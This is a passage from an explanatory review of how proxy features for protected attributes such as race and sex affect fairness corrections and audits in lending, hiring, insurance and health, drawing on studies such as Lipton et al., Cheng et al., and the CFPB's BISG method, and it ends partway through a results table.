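Another of their simulations shows that automatic screening can pick a feature irrelevant to the outcome. The outcome depended on feature Z₁ but not on feature Z₃, and the averages of both differed between the two hidden groups. When the difference was 6 standard deviations for Z₁ and 12 for Z₃, the screening tended to choose Z₃ as the proxy. A separate procedure for selecting predictors also put Z₃ into the outcome model in about half the ten runs, which raised the error. When the difference for Z₃ was only 3 standard deviations, the screening always chose Z₁.

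Lin and Booth treat Z₁ as the correct choice, but Z₃ identifies group membership better whenever the group averages are further apart on Z₃ than on Z₁. In a milder version of the simulation, with differences of 2 standard deviations on Z₁ and 4 on Z₃, the screening chose Z₁ in seven of ten runs. Even with a perfectly fitted model, groups based on Z₁ alone would misplace about 14% of people, compared with about 2% for Z₃. A feature that is useless for predicting the outcome can be an excellent proxy, and the mistake in this simulation was using Z₃ as a predictor.

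### People who lack the typical trait

A correction can also harm individuals in the group it is meant to help, even if every feature involved is a genuine proxy. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated 2,000 job applicants, about half of them women. The women had 5 years of work experience on average, and the men had 11. The women also had longer hair. The employer had always hired on experience alone, and an applicant with just over ten years of experience had a 50% chance of being hired.

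They then trained a classifier with a constraint that limited the link between its decisions and sex. The training used each applicant's recorded sex, but the finished classifier received only experience and hair length. It selected men and women at nearly equal rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience, who would have had about a 99% chance of being hired under the old process. It also accepted several long-haired men who would not have got the job on experience alone.

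Putting hair length on a proxy list and penalising its correlation with the score would not prevent this. In these data, people with longer hair tend to have less experience, so a score based on experience alone tends to be lower for them. A linear model that still rewards experience can remove that correlation only by adding points for long hair.

Lipton and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost the same rate, so the researchers simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features, such as country and areas of interest, predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. In the test half of the data, the constraint turned 43 acceptances into rejections. Five of the 43 were women, all with features more typical of men.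 Many of those who gained were men with features more typical of women.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) explains how this could make matters worse over time. An admissions model can reach parity by favouring sub-fields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A woman who wants to study machine learning then has a lower chance of admission, and other women have a reason to avoid the field.

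Lipton and colleagues point out that adding features that predict the protected attribute but not the outcome can improve a constrained classifier's results. This also gives developers a perverse incentive to start collecting features like hair length.

Legal considerations aside, they favour using the protected attribute openly and setting a separate cut-off for each group. The employer would then hire the most experienced women and the most experienced men, regardless of their hair. They prove that, for given hiring rates in each group, no classifier that lacks the attribute can be more accurate than the best separate cut-offs. In the admissions data, the unconstrained model admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The constraint raised this to 77.6% at most. Separate cut-offs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and nearly 100% while losing less than one further percentage point of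 accuracy.

Developers who need a proxy list can rarely use separate cut-offs, because these require each person's protected attribute at the time of the decision. The developer usually lacks that information or is not allowed to use it. But a lender can compare its decisions before and after a correction and look at the people who went from approval to refusal. If some of them have unusually strong records, the correction may be penalising them for lacking a trait typical of their group.

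## When a proxy is left off the list

If a correction covers only some of the proxies for race, a model can often get much the same information from the others. When a penalty reduces the model's reliance on postcode, training puts more weight on other features that help it match past decisions, such as the applicant's employer or surname.

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this redundant encoding, and notes that it can lead to discrimination even if nobody has recognised it. For example, if a gay user's Facebook profile no longer listed their sex or whether they were interested in men or women, their sexuality would almost certainly not be hidden, because years of online activity contain the same information.

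### Three features with the same information

Suppose a lender has three features, f₁, f₂ and f₃. Each equals S plus its own random noise. S and the three noise terms are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Each feature then has a variance of 2 and a correlation with S of 1/√2, or about 0.707.

The lender lists only f₁ and penalises the model until its scores are uncorrelated with f₁. The model can't use f₂ by itself, because f₂ has a correlation of 0.5 with f₁. But it can subtract half of f₁ from f₂, which leaves half of S plus some noise:

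Correlation of f₂ − ½f₁ with S = 0.5 / √1.5 = 0.408

If the lender lists f₂ as well, the model can subtract a third of each listed feature from f₃, and the correlation falls to 0.289. In general, listing k features and omitting one still allows a correlation of 1/√((k + 1)(k + 2)). Each added feature lowers the correlation by less than the one before. It takes nine listed features to bring the correlation below 0.1, and it never reaches zero while one proxy is missing.

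A list will often omit more than one proxy, and the model can then combine the omitted ones. The table shows the ceiling in this case, calculated with the formula for a set of proxies, √(T − R²). It also shows the result of deleting the listed features instead of penalising them.

| Features on the list | Penalty, using one unlisted feature | Penalty, using all unlisted features | Deletion, using all unlisted features |
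|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.707 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| One | 0.408 | 0.500 | 0.816 |
| Two | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.707 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deletion is much less effective than a penalty when the list is incomplete, because it doesn't remove the information about S in the remaining features. Deleting two of the three proxies still leaves a model that can use the third to track S as closely as either deleted feature did.

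The remaining correlations are large enough to produce substantially different approval rates for the two groups. Each feature here is built like the neighbourhood rating in the earlier example, which alone gave approval rates of 84% and 16%. Under the same assumptions, with f₁ on the list, a score of f₂ − ½f₁ would still approve 67% of one group and 33% of the other. With two features listed, the rates would be 62% and 38%.

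A short list does worse when there are many proxies. If the lender had 100 features like these and listed three, the model could still reach a correlation of 0.49 with S.

These figures depend on the noise being independent. If all three features had the same noise, they would be copies, and penalising one would penalise them all. The worst proxies to omit are therefore those that correlate with the attribute for different reasons than the listed ones do. On COMPAS, omitting the score text would probably do little harm if the decile score was listed, because the two contain nearly the same information. Omitting the duration column, which had the highest correlation with race of any feature Zhao and colleagues measured, could do much more harm.

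### Deleting the proxies one at a time

The label-flipping results for Adult and COMPAS described earlier come from a larger experiment by Ceccon and colleagues on seven datasets, two of them made up of medical images. In each one, they measured how well the other inputs predict the protected attribute, and how much the equal opportunity gap grows when they flip the disadvantaged group's favourable labels in the training data. (Adult appears twice because they tested it with two protected attributes.)

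| Dataset and prediction | Protected attribute | AUC for the attribute | Gap with original labels | Gap with all favourable labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, disease from chest X-rays | Sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Adult, income | Marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Crime, violent crime in US communities | Race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Adult, income | Sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, tumours from skin photographs | Skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
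| German, credit risk | Age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, reoffending | Race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Folktables, employment | Race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The four cases with the strongest proxies have the largest increases, and the gap hardly moves in the two with the weakest. But these datasets differ in many other ways, so Ceccon and colleagues also varied the proxies within a single dataset:

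1. Delete the feature that correlates most strongly with the protected attribute.
2. Retrain the classifier that predicts the attribute, to see how much information the remaining features contain.
3. Retrain the outcome model with various shares of the labels flipped, and measure the gap each time.
4. Repeat until the classifier does no better than guessing.

They report this experiment for sex on Adult and race on Folktables. On both, as the AUC for predicting the attribute fell, the gap grew more slowly with the share of flipped labels. The change was larger on Adult, where the proxies were stronger. This is good evidence that omitted proxies cause harm, since the labels were equally biased at every stage and only the number of proxies left in the model changed.

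The effect of leaving one proxy off the list depends on the dataset. In Adult, with marital status as the protected attribute, deleting only the strongest proxy greatly narrowed both the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps. That proxy was probably the "relationship" feature, since the value "Husband" implies that a person is married. In Folktables, deleting the strongest proxy made hardly any difference.

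A developer without data on the protected attribute can't copy this procedure, because Ceccon and colleagues used that data to choose which feature to delete and when to stop. The developer has to guess both, and may stop while the remaining features still predict the attribute well.

### Recovering race from health records

If information about race is spread over many features, a long enough set of inputs might reveal it almost perfectly, and no list of proxies could be complete. Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, using the records of 5.2 million US primary care patients with a recorded surname and a single self-reported race or ethnicity. The records came from a database that covers more than 7.7 million people in all 50 states.

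They trained a type of model called a random forest to predict race, first from names and addresses alone. These inputs were census-style probabilities, such as how common a surname is in each racial group. They then added age, sex, marital status, language, insurance, vital signs, allergies, diagnoses and procedures, for a total of 1,232 features.

The extra features helped very little. Cheng and colleagues measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits groups of very different sizes and equals 1 for a perfect model. It rose from 0.933 to 0.944 when every patient counted equally, and from 0.585 to 0.621 when every racial group did. The share of each group that the model identified correctly shows where it failed:

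| Group | Share of patients | Identified from name and address | Identified from all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75.5% | 95.8% | 96.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.6% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Black | 9.0% | 40.1% | 44.2% |
| Asian | 2.2% | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 0.5% | 3.7% | 7.3% |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 0.2% | 7.0% | 7.4% |

Even with all the features, the model identified fewer than half of the Black patients as Black. Cheng and colleagues had chosen the 1,000 diagnosis codes partly for their statistical association with race, which gave the model a good chance of succeeding.

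The theory that race becomes obvious with enough data depends on each feature supplying independent evidence. Medical features don't, since a patient with one chronic illness is more likely to have others, whatever their race. In the three-feature example, where the noise is independent, three features explain 75% of the variation in S and 1,000 would explain 99.9%. If the noise in any two features has a correlation of 0.5, three features explain 60% and 1,000 explain only 67%.

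The other features add little information about race beyond what names and addresses provide, which is encouraging for a developer who penalises dependence on those two. Deleting them is less promising, because the remaining health records contain much of the same information. When Cheng and colleagues trained models without names and addresses, performance at predicting race rose with each batch of features and approached, but never reached, the level achieved with names and addresses alone.

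A lender's model can produce a gap between groups even when it can't reliably predict any one applicant's group. A modest correlation between the omitted proxy and group membership is enough over thousands of applicants.

Evidence from criminal justice also suggests that a short list can work. California requires prosecutors' offices to hide explicit mentions of race or ethnicity, skin tone and people's names in police reports so that charging decisions are race-blind. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested bc2, a tool that masks these details, by training logistic regressions to predict race from the masked reports. Masking made race much harder to predict, especially in reports that had contained strong clues. The remaining predictability was close to that of a weakly informed guess, such as one based on whether a report came from Idaho or Mississippi.

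### Why reviewers miss complex proxies

A reviewer who checks features one at a time can approve a set that reveals the attribute even though no single feature does. Suppose half of group A rent in the city and half own homes in the countryside, while half of group B rent in the countryside and half own homes in the city. In both groups, half the people rent and half live in the city, so neither feature alone correlates with group membership, but the two together reveal it exactly.

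Listing both features wouldn't solve the problem if the correction penalises each one separately. If a model predicted group membership perfectly, its predictions would be uncorrelated with renting and with living in the city, so the penalty would be zero. The developer would have to list the combination as a separate feature, which means knowing about it beforehand.

Real data are rarely that neat, and it is probably more common for many weak proxies to combine into a strong one. If 20 features each have a correlation of 0.2 with S and their noise is independent, a reviewer with a cut-off of 0.25 would approve them all. Their average, however, has a correlation of 0.67 with S, which is higher than the correlation between the relationship feature and sex in the Adult dataset.

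Drop-one analysis, in which lenders remove a single feature and retrain, fails for a related reason. In the three-feature example, removing any one feature lowers the highest possible correlation with S only from 0.866 to 0.816. A reviewer who removed each feature in turn would see only small changes and might conclude that none of the features mattered.

Reviewers who rely on intuition can also choose the wrong features. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Gillis of mortgage applications in Boston, in which ordinary credit-pricing inputs predicted race better than postcode, the standard example of a proxy for race in US lending. A lender that listed only postcode would have missed these stronger predictors, partly because they have an obvious business purpose.

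Subject expertise may not help much in finding missing proxies. Cheng and colleagues describe work by Adam and colleagues on clinical notes from Boston and New York, where models told Black and white patients apart with an AUC of up to 0.83. More than 40 physicians who read the same notes could not identify the patients' race. In a more extreme case, Ceccon and colleagues' classifier predicted sex from chest X-rays almost perfectly, though no single pixel is a proxy that an expert could list.

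Tests designed for simple proxies, including tests that look for a narrow range in which one group is concentrated, also miss features that indicate group membership only when combined. Sharma's feature adjuster calculates its corrections from features that passed his test, which works only because those features can still indicate group membership together.

### Side effects on other protected attributes

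A list can be complete for one protected attribute and still leave people worse off because of another. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, measured how often this happens. They corrected models for one attribute while ignoring the other, using five datasets that each record two protected attributes, such as sex and race. They tried 11 correction methods on four types of model and measured three fairness gaps, averaging each result over 20 runs.

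The gap for the ignored attribute widened in 57.5% of cases, but random changes to the predictions would widen it in roughly half. The widening was both statistically significant and large in 29.1% of cases, which is a better indication of harm.

Large increases occurred in 63.3% of cases with Fair-SMOTE, which adds synthetic records until the groups are balanced in the training data, but in only 3.3% with a method that adjusts a finished model's outputs to equalise error rates. Chen and colleagues suggest that balancing the data for one attribute can make it less balanced for another.

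They explain the mechanism most clearly for reject option classification, which approves people near the cut-off if they are in the disadvantaged group and refuses the others near it. When the method corrects for sex, many of the people near the cut-off are non-white men and white women, because each has one characteristic associated with approval and one with refusal. Approving the women and refusing the men narrows the gap between the sexes but widens the gap between racial groups.

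Chen and colleagues also found that side effects were less common when people in one advantaged group were more likely to be in the other, with a rank correlation of −0.64 across the ten combinations of dataset and corrected attribute. This makes sense in principle, since correcting for one of two identical attributes would correct for both. But the attributes in these datasets were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.10. The relation between them is also not the whole explanation, because in two healthcare datasets with almost the same correlation, correcting for sex widened the racial gap in 74.2% of cases in one and 48.5% in the other.

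All 11 methods used the recorded attribute. A developer working from a proxy list should expect similar side effects, and the list adds another way for them to arise. In the earlier example, suppose steady income were a proxy for sex and the neighbourhood rating tracked race. A correction for sex would remove steady income and leave the score to depend entirely on the neighbourhood rating. The approval gap between racial groups would grow from 0.52 to 0.68, even though the list for sex contained no mistakes.

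Leaving out a proxy may harm people in a group that nobody thought to measure. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of pay, which may be lower both for women and for people who look after children. A correction based only on gender could disadvantage men who look after children.

One way to limit such conflicts is to change the training data as little as possible. In *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) present a method that changes only the recorded protected attribute of selected people. They argue that adding or removing whole records is riskier because it alters the relationships among all the features.

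Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, found a similar problem in language models, which have no list of features. They trained three small models from 2023 and 2024 to avoid gender stereotypes in multiple-choice questions, then tested them on nine protected attributes. Overall scores improved for most attributes, but they hid declines on questions that gave too little information for an answer, where the correct choice was always some version of "unknown". On these questions, all three models became significantly worse for physical appearance, and results for sexual orientation and disability also got worse.

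Correcting for several attributes at once avoids some of these problems and lowers accuracy only slightly. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell by 2.1% on average when the methods corrected for one attribute and by 2.4% when they corrected for two. The F1-score, which is more sensitive to errors on the rarer outcome, fell by 0.8% with one attribute and 1.7% with two. They applied the corrections together because a second correction made separately can undo the first.

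They judged the joint corrections by the largest gap between any two combined groups, such as white men and non-white women. Three of the methods narrowed this gap in at least 90% of cases, while reject option classification did so in 6.7%. A developer without data on the attributes would need a separate proxy list for each one, and leaving a proxy off any list could bring back the gap for that attribute.

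## When a proxy's errors follow place, income or the outcome

A proxy that is right about most people can still badly misstate a gap between groups, because the people it gets wrong may differ from the rest in income or in their chance of approval. The best-documented example is the method US regulators have used to estimate race from surname and address.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

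Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, gives each person a probability of belonging to each racial or ethnic group. It starts from the census breakdown of people with the same surname and then updates it for where the person lives. For someone with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is:

P(r given s, g) = P(r given s) × P(g given r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

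The first factor is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and the second is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) works through the example of a person named Smith who lives in California.

| Group | Share of Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | Probability |
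|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 0.0580 | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 0.0134 | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.0043 | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.0029 | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.0013 | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.0007 | 0.8% |

The products add up to 0.0806, so the probability that this person is Black is 0.0134 / 0.0806, or 16.6%. The surname alone gave 22.2%. The figure falls because only 6% of Black Americans live in California, compared with 12% of all Americans. In practice the CFPB used much smaller areas than states, usually census block groups.

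Multiplying the two factors is correct only if, within each group, surname is unrelated to place of residence. This is doubtful because relatives with the same surname often live near one another. If Black people named Smith were twice as likely as Black people in general to live in California, the correct probability in the example would be 28.5%. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a fix by Greengard and Gelman, who use state voter files to count surnames and locations together. Another variant, BIFSG, adds a factor for first name and must also assume that first name is unrelated to surname and place of residence within each group.

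The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded the applicant's race. BISG did well for Black applicants by the usual measures, with an AUC of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.70. But by the CFPB's counts, BISG assigned only 39% of them a probability of 80% or more of being Black. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, the correlation was 0.06. The CFPB excluded 12% of the original applications, almost all because the surname wasn't on the census list.

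BISG estimated that 7.5% of applicants were Black, but the actual share was 6.2%. The CFPB suggests this is because the census figures describe all adults. In 2010, Black people made up 12% of US adults but only 6% of mortgage applicants. If Black and Hispanic Californians named Smith were half as likely as other Smiths in the state to apply for a mortgage, the chance that an applicant named Smith was Black would be 9.3%, but BISG would still estimate it at 16.6%.

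### The dispute over Ally

BISG became controversial when the government used it against the car lender Ally, which financed loans that dealers arranged. Ally set a minimum interest rate based on the borrower's credit risk, and the dealer could add a markup of up to 2.5 percentage points, or 2 points on loans of more than five years (CFPB consent order, 2013). Ally shared the extra revenue with the dealer.

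In December 2013, the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered Ally to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty. They had concluded that more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers paid higher markups than similar white borrowers. The difference for Black borrowers was 0.29 percentage points, according to the law firm Goodwin's note *CFPB and DOJ Enter Into First Joint Fair Lending Consent Order* (2013). American Banker's *CFPB, DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry* quotes an estimate that this would cost the average Black borrower over $300 over the life of the loan. Ally denied the allegations.

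Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so these figures all depended on surnames and addresses. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), which represents lenders, commissioned a study from the consultancy Charles River Associates. The study, *Fair Lending* (Baines and Courchane, 2014), examined about 8.2 million car finance contracts (Consumer Finance Monitor, *AFSA vehicle sales finance study finds significant flaws in CFPB disparate impact*, 2014). It also tested BISG on mortgage data that included race. BISG estimated that 11% of applicants were Black when the real share was 7.8%, an overcount of 41%. It also inflated the disparity in interest paid by Black borrowers by 87%, according to the trade magazine F&I and Showroom. AFSA's summary of the study, also titled *Fair Lending*, concludes that proxy error and legitimate business factors "largely explained" the differences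 in dealers' markups.

The CFPB's reply is known mainly from documents its opponents published. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), by the House Financial Services Committee's Republican staff, quotes draft talking points in which the CFPB argued that mortgage applicants are unrepresentative, so the overcount might be smaller or absent for other loans. The staff answered that car buyers are unrepresentative too, since 19% of Black households owned no vehicle, compared with 6.8% of white households. This gap makes some overcount likely, but neither side could measure its size without data on the race of car borrowers.

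The same report quotes an internal CFPB memo about three other lenders. When the analysts accounted for credit tier, loan length and whether the car was new or used, the disparities for Black and Hispanic borrowers fell by about half. This is the critics' best evidence that the published disparities were too large, though about half of the disparity remained. The memo also says that one lender tested the proxy on its own mortgage data and correctly identified only 19 of every 100 Black applicants. That result may have little bearing on the CFPB's estimates, because the CFPB used the probabilities themselves instead of sorting people into groups with a cut-off.

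The committee staff describe a hypothetical dealer with mostly Hispanic customers that adds 2.5 points to every loan, and another with mostly white customers that adds nothing. Each dealer treats all its customers alike, but across both dealers Hispanic borrowers would pay an average markup of 2 points and white borrowers 0.5. Perfect data on race would show the same gap, so this disagreement is about whether a lender should answer for differences between dealers, not about the proxy.

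Congress voided the CFPB's guidance on car lending in 2018, but the argument about BISG continued. AFSA's *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) raised similar objections to a newer study that again found disparities.

An overcount doesn't by itself explain why a disparity would look too large, because random errors make two groups look more alike.

### Labels, weights and neighbourhoods

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how an inaccurate proxy can exaggerate a gap between groups. For example, a bank might serve two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poorer one has the reverse. If the bank approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, it approves 70% of group A and 30% of group B.

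The real gap in loan approval rates is 40 percentage points. An auditor who labels all residents as members of their neighbourhood's majority group would find a gap of 100 points, because they would count everyone from group B who got a loan as a member of group A, and everyone from group A who was refused as a member of group B.

Chen and colleagues propose using weights instead of labels. Each resident of the richer neighbourhood would count as 0.7 of a person in group A and 0.3 in group B. The weights give the right answer in this example, but they give a wrong one if the bank treats neighbours from different groups differently. The first two rows below are Chen and colleagues' examples, and the other two apply the same method to new approval rates.

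| Approval rates in the richer and poorer neighbourhoods | Real gap | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: 100% and 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Group A: 70% and 20%; group B: 80% and 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Group A: 80% and 30%; group B: 70% and 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |
| Group A: 60% in both; group B: 40% in both | 20 | 8 | 3 |

Labels exaggerate the gap when approval depends heavily on the neighbourhood, and shrink it when approval depends mainly on the group. The error from weights depends only on how the bank treats neighbours:

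Weighted gap = real gap − (average covariance of group and approval within neighbourhoods) / (variance of group membership)

In the third row, the covariance within each neighbourhood is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.021. Dividing by the variance of 0.25 gives an error of 0.084, which lowers the estimated gap from 30 points to about 22. Weighting therefore understates the gap when a bank favours group A over its neighbours from group B, which is the behaviour a regulator would most want to catch.

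A regression on the probabilities can produce a much larger error. In the first row, approval rises from 0 to 100% as the probability of belonging to group A rises from 0.3 to 0.7. A straight line through those two points implies a gap of 250 percentage points between a person certain to belong to group A and one certain to belong to group B. That is impossible for an approval rate, but a similar exaggeration in an interest rate might look plausible. Elzayn, Black and colleagues derive the size of this error in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* and show that, under certain conditions, the real gap lies between the weighted and regression estimates.

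Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, with the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract as the only proxy. Labels overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weights understated them. Labels overstated the gaps mainly because they missed many of the Black and Hispanic applicants living outside areas where their own group predominated, who were more likely to be approved than those living in such areas.

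Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% made the overstatement worse and increased the share of people with no label from 6.5% to 63%. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding that a low cut-off is best, because it did better only where two opposite errors happened to offset each other.

These results support the critics' view that BISG can overstate disparities, at least when an auditor uses cut-offs. They don't show that the Ally figures were too high, because the CFPB used the probabilities directly. That could have overstated or understated the disparities, depending on how the probabilities were used in the analysis.

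Weighting people by their estimated probability of belonging to each group gives the right approval gap if approval is unrelated to group membership once the proxy's inputs are known. A developer auditing a model has an advantage here over a regulator auditing a dealer, because a model's decisions depend only on its inputs. The developer can meet the condition by estimating the probabilities from all of those inputs, but data that link race to them in a similar population are hard to find.

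### Voters and car insurance in North Carolina

Auditors often put an estimated race label into a regression in place of the real one, and insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are considering tests that would allow this. Xin, Hooker and Huang study the consequences in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. They linked about 1.85 million voters in 100 North Carolina postcodes, who had stated their race when they registered, to car insurance premiums from a comparison website. The premiums are averages for a standard driver by postcode, age and sex, so racial differences can arise only through those three characteristics. They then used BIFSG to give each voter the most probable race label.

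The 73.9% accuracy that the paper gives for Black voters is the share of people labelled Black who are Black. The method correctly labelled only 65% of Black voters and labelled 32% as white.

Xin and colleagues prove that labels with errors turn each group's estimated effect into a mixture of the real ones:

Expected average for a label = the sum over all groups of (the group's share of people with that label) × (the group's real average)

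By reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. The group labelled Black was 74% Black and 22% white, so this mixing would put its average premium $2.08 above the true white average. The group labelled white included many Black voters, which would put its average $0.37 above the true white average. The expected gap between the two groups is therefore $1.71. The table compares this prediction with the gaps measured using the labels. The last two columns adjust for age, sex and the postcode's income, poverty and unemployment.

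| Gap with white voters, dollars a month | Reported race | Predicted from mixing alone | Estimated labels | Reported race, adjusted | Estimated labels, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | 1.74 | 2.27 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | 1.34 | 1.39 |

Mixing alone should have shrunk the gap for Black voters by 36%. The labels instead overstated it by 29% before the adjustments and by 31% after them. For Hispanic and Asian voters, the labels understated the unadjusted gap and came close to the adjusted one. An auditor who knew only that the labels were imperfect couldn't have predicted whether they would overstate or understate a gap.

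The gap for Black voters grew because BIFSG tends to assign people to the group that predominates where they live, so its errors followed place. For every 100 Black residents a postcode had above the number implied by the statewide share, BIFSG labelled about 22 more people as Black than its average error would account for. (The paper's formula for this miscount has the opposite sign, but its reported averages fit only this direction.) It often labelled Black voters in mostly white postcodes as white and white voters in mostly Black postcodes as Black. If premiums are higher in mostly Black postcodes, the people labelled Black will tend to be those who pay more, whatever their race, as in the two-neighbourhood example.

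Xin and colleagues also prove that errors must reduce the variation between groups if they are balanced, meaning that as many Black people are labeled white as white people are labeled Black. In their data, 140,072 Black voters were labeled white and 82,036 white voters were labeled Black. They describe these errors as comparatively balanced, but the counts differ enough that the theorem is at best a rough guide here.

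The experiment also exaggerates the role of place. Its premiums are the same for everyone of the same age and sex in a postcode, while real premiums also depend on driving records, credit and cars, which vary between neighbours. The 29% figure therefore shows that such errors can be large, but it isn't an estimate of the error in a real insurer's audit.

Some newer methods try to correct these errors. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues combine BISG with a model called BIRDiE, which reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84% on North Carolina's voter file. They assume that among people of the same race in the same place, surname is unrelated to the outcome. This seems reasonable for many outcomes but could fail if, for example, a surname indicates a national origin that also affects income. *Imputing Race* compares several methods on federal small-business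 loans with self-reported race, and warns that the choice of method can change a study's conclusions.

### A neighbourhood index in Medicare payment

Errors that follow place also affect proxies for disadvantage. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison publish the Area Deprivation Index, which ranks US neighbourhoods by combining 17 census measures of income, education, employment and housing. In 2023, Medicare began using the index in ACO REACH, a programme that gives groups of doctors and hospitals a spending target for their patients. Groups with more patients from deprived neighbourhoods received a higher target.

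Hannan and colleagues argued in *Health Affairs* in 2023 that home values dominate the index because its makers don't put the 17 measures on a common scale before combining them. For example, if a simple index subtracted the typical home value in thousands of dollars from the poverty rate in percentage points, a neighbourhood with 40% poverty and $600,000 homes would score −560. One with 10% poverty and $150,000 homes would score −140 and so count as more deprived. Poor neighbourhoods in expensive cities such as New York can therefore appear well off, even though many of their residents rent and gain nothing from high property prices.

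The index's makers replied that it is the most thoroughly validated tool of its kind and that many studies have linked it to health outcomes. This is good reason to think the index predicts health well on average across the country, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because the index could still misrank neighbourhoods in a few expensive cities.

Medicare changed its ACO REACH formula for 2024, adding a ranking within each state and a measure of whether the patient receives a low-income drug subsidy. The subsidy is probably the more useful addition, since it describes the patient rather than the neighbourhood. A ranking within New York State still compares the Bronx with upstate towns where homes are cheap. The programme is due to end on 31 December 2026.

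### Before using a published correlation

The correlation between a feature and group membership depends on the groups' relative sizes, so a developer who finds one in a published study should first compare those sizes with the ones in their own population. Suppose a feature is present in 40% of group B and 10% of group A. If the groups are the same size, the feature's correlation with membership is 0.35, and someone with the feature has an 80% chance of belonging to group B. If group B makes up only 5% of the developer's applicants, the correlation falls to 0.20 and the chance to 17%, although the rates within each group are the same. It is safer to use the study's rates within each group to recalculate the correlation than to copy the correlation.

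Even those rates may not hold for loan applicants, who can differ from the public, as the mortgage figures showed. The age of the data matters too. In 2014 the CFPB was still using surname data from the 2000 census, the latest available. The study's categories also need to match the developer's, because a high average can hide a group for which the proxy barely works. BISG's correlation for American Indians and Alaska Natives, for example, was 0.06.

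The hardest check is whether the proxy's errors are related to the outcome. It requires at least a small sample of the developer's own applicants whose protected attribute is known. Within each actual group, the developer can compare approval rates for the people the proxy identifies correctly and the people it misses. If the Black applicants it misses are approved more often than those it identifies, the proxy's labels will make the approval rate for Black applicants look too low. Without such a sample, the developer can at best work out a range of possible gaps in approval rates, and that range may be wide even if the proxy's published correlation is high.

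## How much fairness results change with the choice of features

Zhao and colleagues ran FairRF, their penalty method, with several different proxy lists, which provides the most direct evidence on how much the choice of list matters. Randomly picked lists did about as well as their chosen list on Adult but brought almost no improvement on COMPAS.

### One method, several lists

Zhao and colleagues compared these versions with the unmitigated model:

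- **Chosen list:** age, relationship and marital status as proxies for sex on Adult; score, decile text and sex as proxies for race on COMPAS.
- **One feature replaced:** the chosen list with one feature, picked at random, swapped for an unrelated one.
- **Random lists:** five lists of the same length picked at random, with the results averaged.
- **Best single feature:** the one candidate that performed best when they tried each alone.
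- **All features:** every input treated as a proxy.
- **Equal weights:** the chosen list, with the same fixed weight on each feature instead of learned weights.
- **Removal:** the chosen features deleted from the data.

The table shows averages over five runs, with standard deviations after the ± sign. EO is the equal opportunity gap, and DP is the demographic parity gap.

| Version | Adult accuracy | Adult EO | Adult DP | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS EO | COMPAS DP |
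|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmitigated | 0.856 ± 0.001 | 0.046 ± 0.006 | 0.089 ± 0.005 | 0.681 ± 0.004 | 0.242 ± 0.021 | 0.171 ± 0.015 |
| Chosen list | 0.832 ± 0.001 | 0.025 ± 0.009 | 0.066 ± 0.004 | 0.661 ± 0.009 | 0.166 ± 0.022 | 0.143 ± 0.021 |
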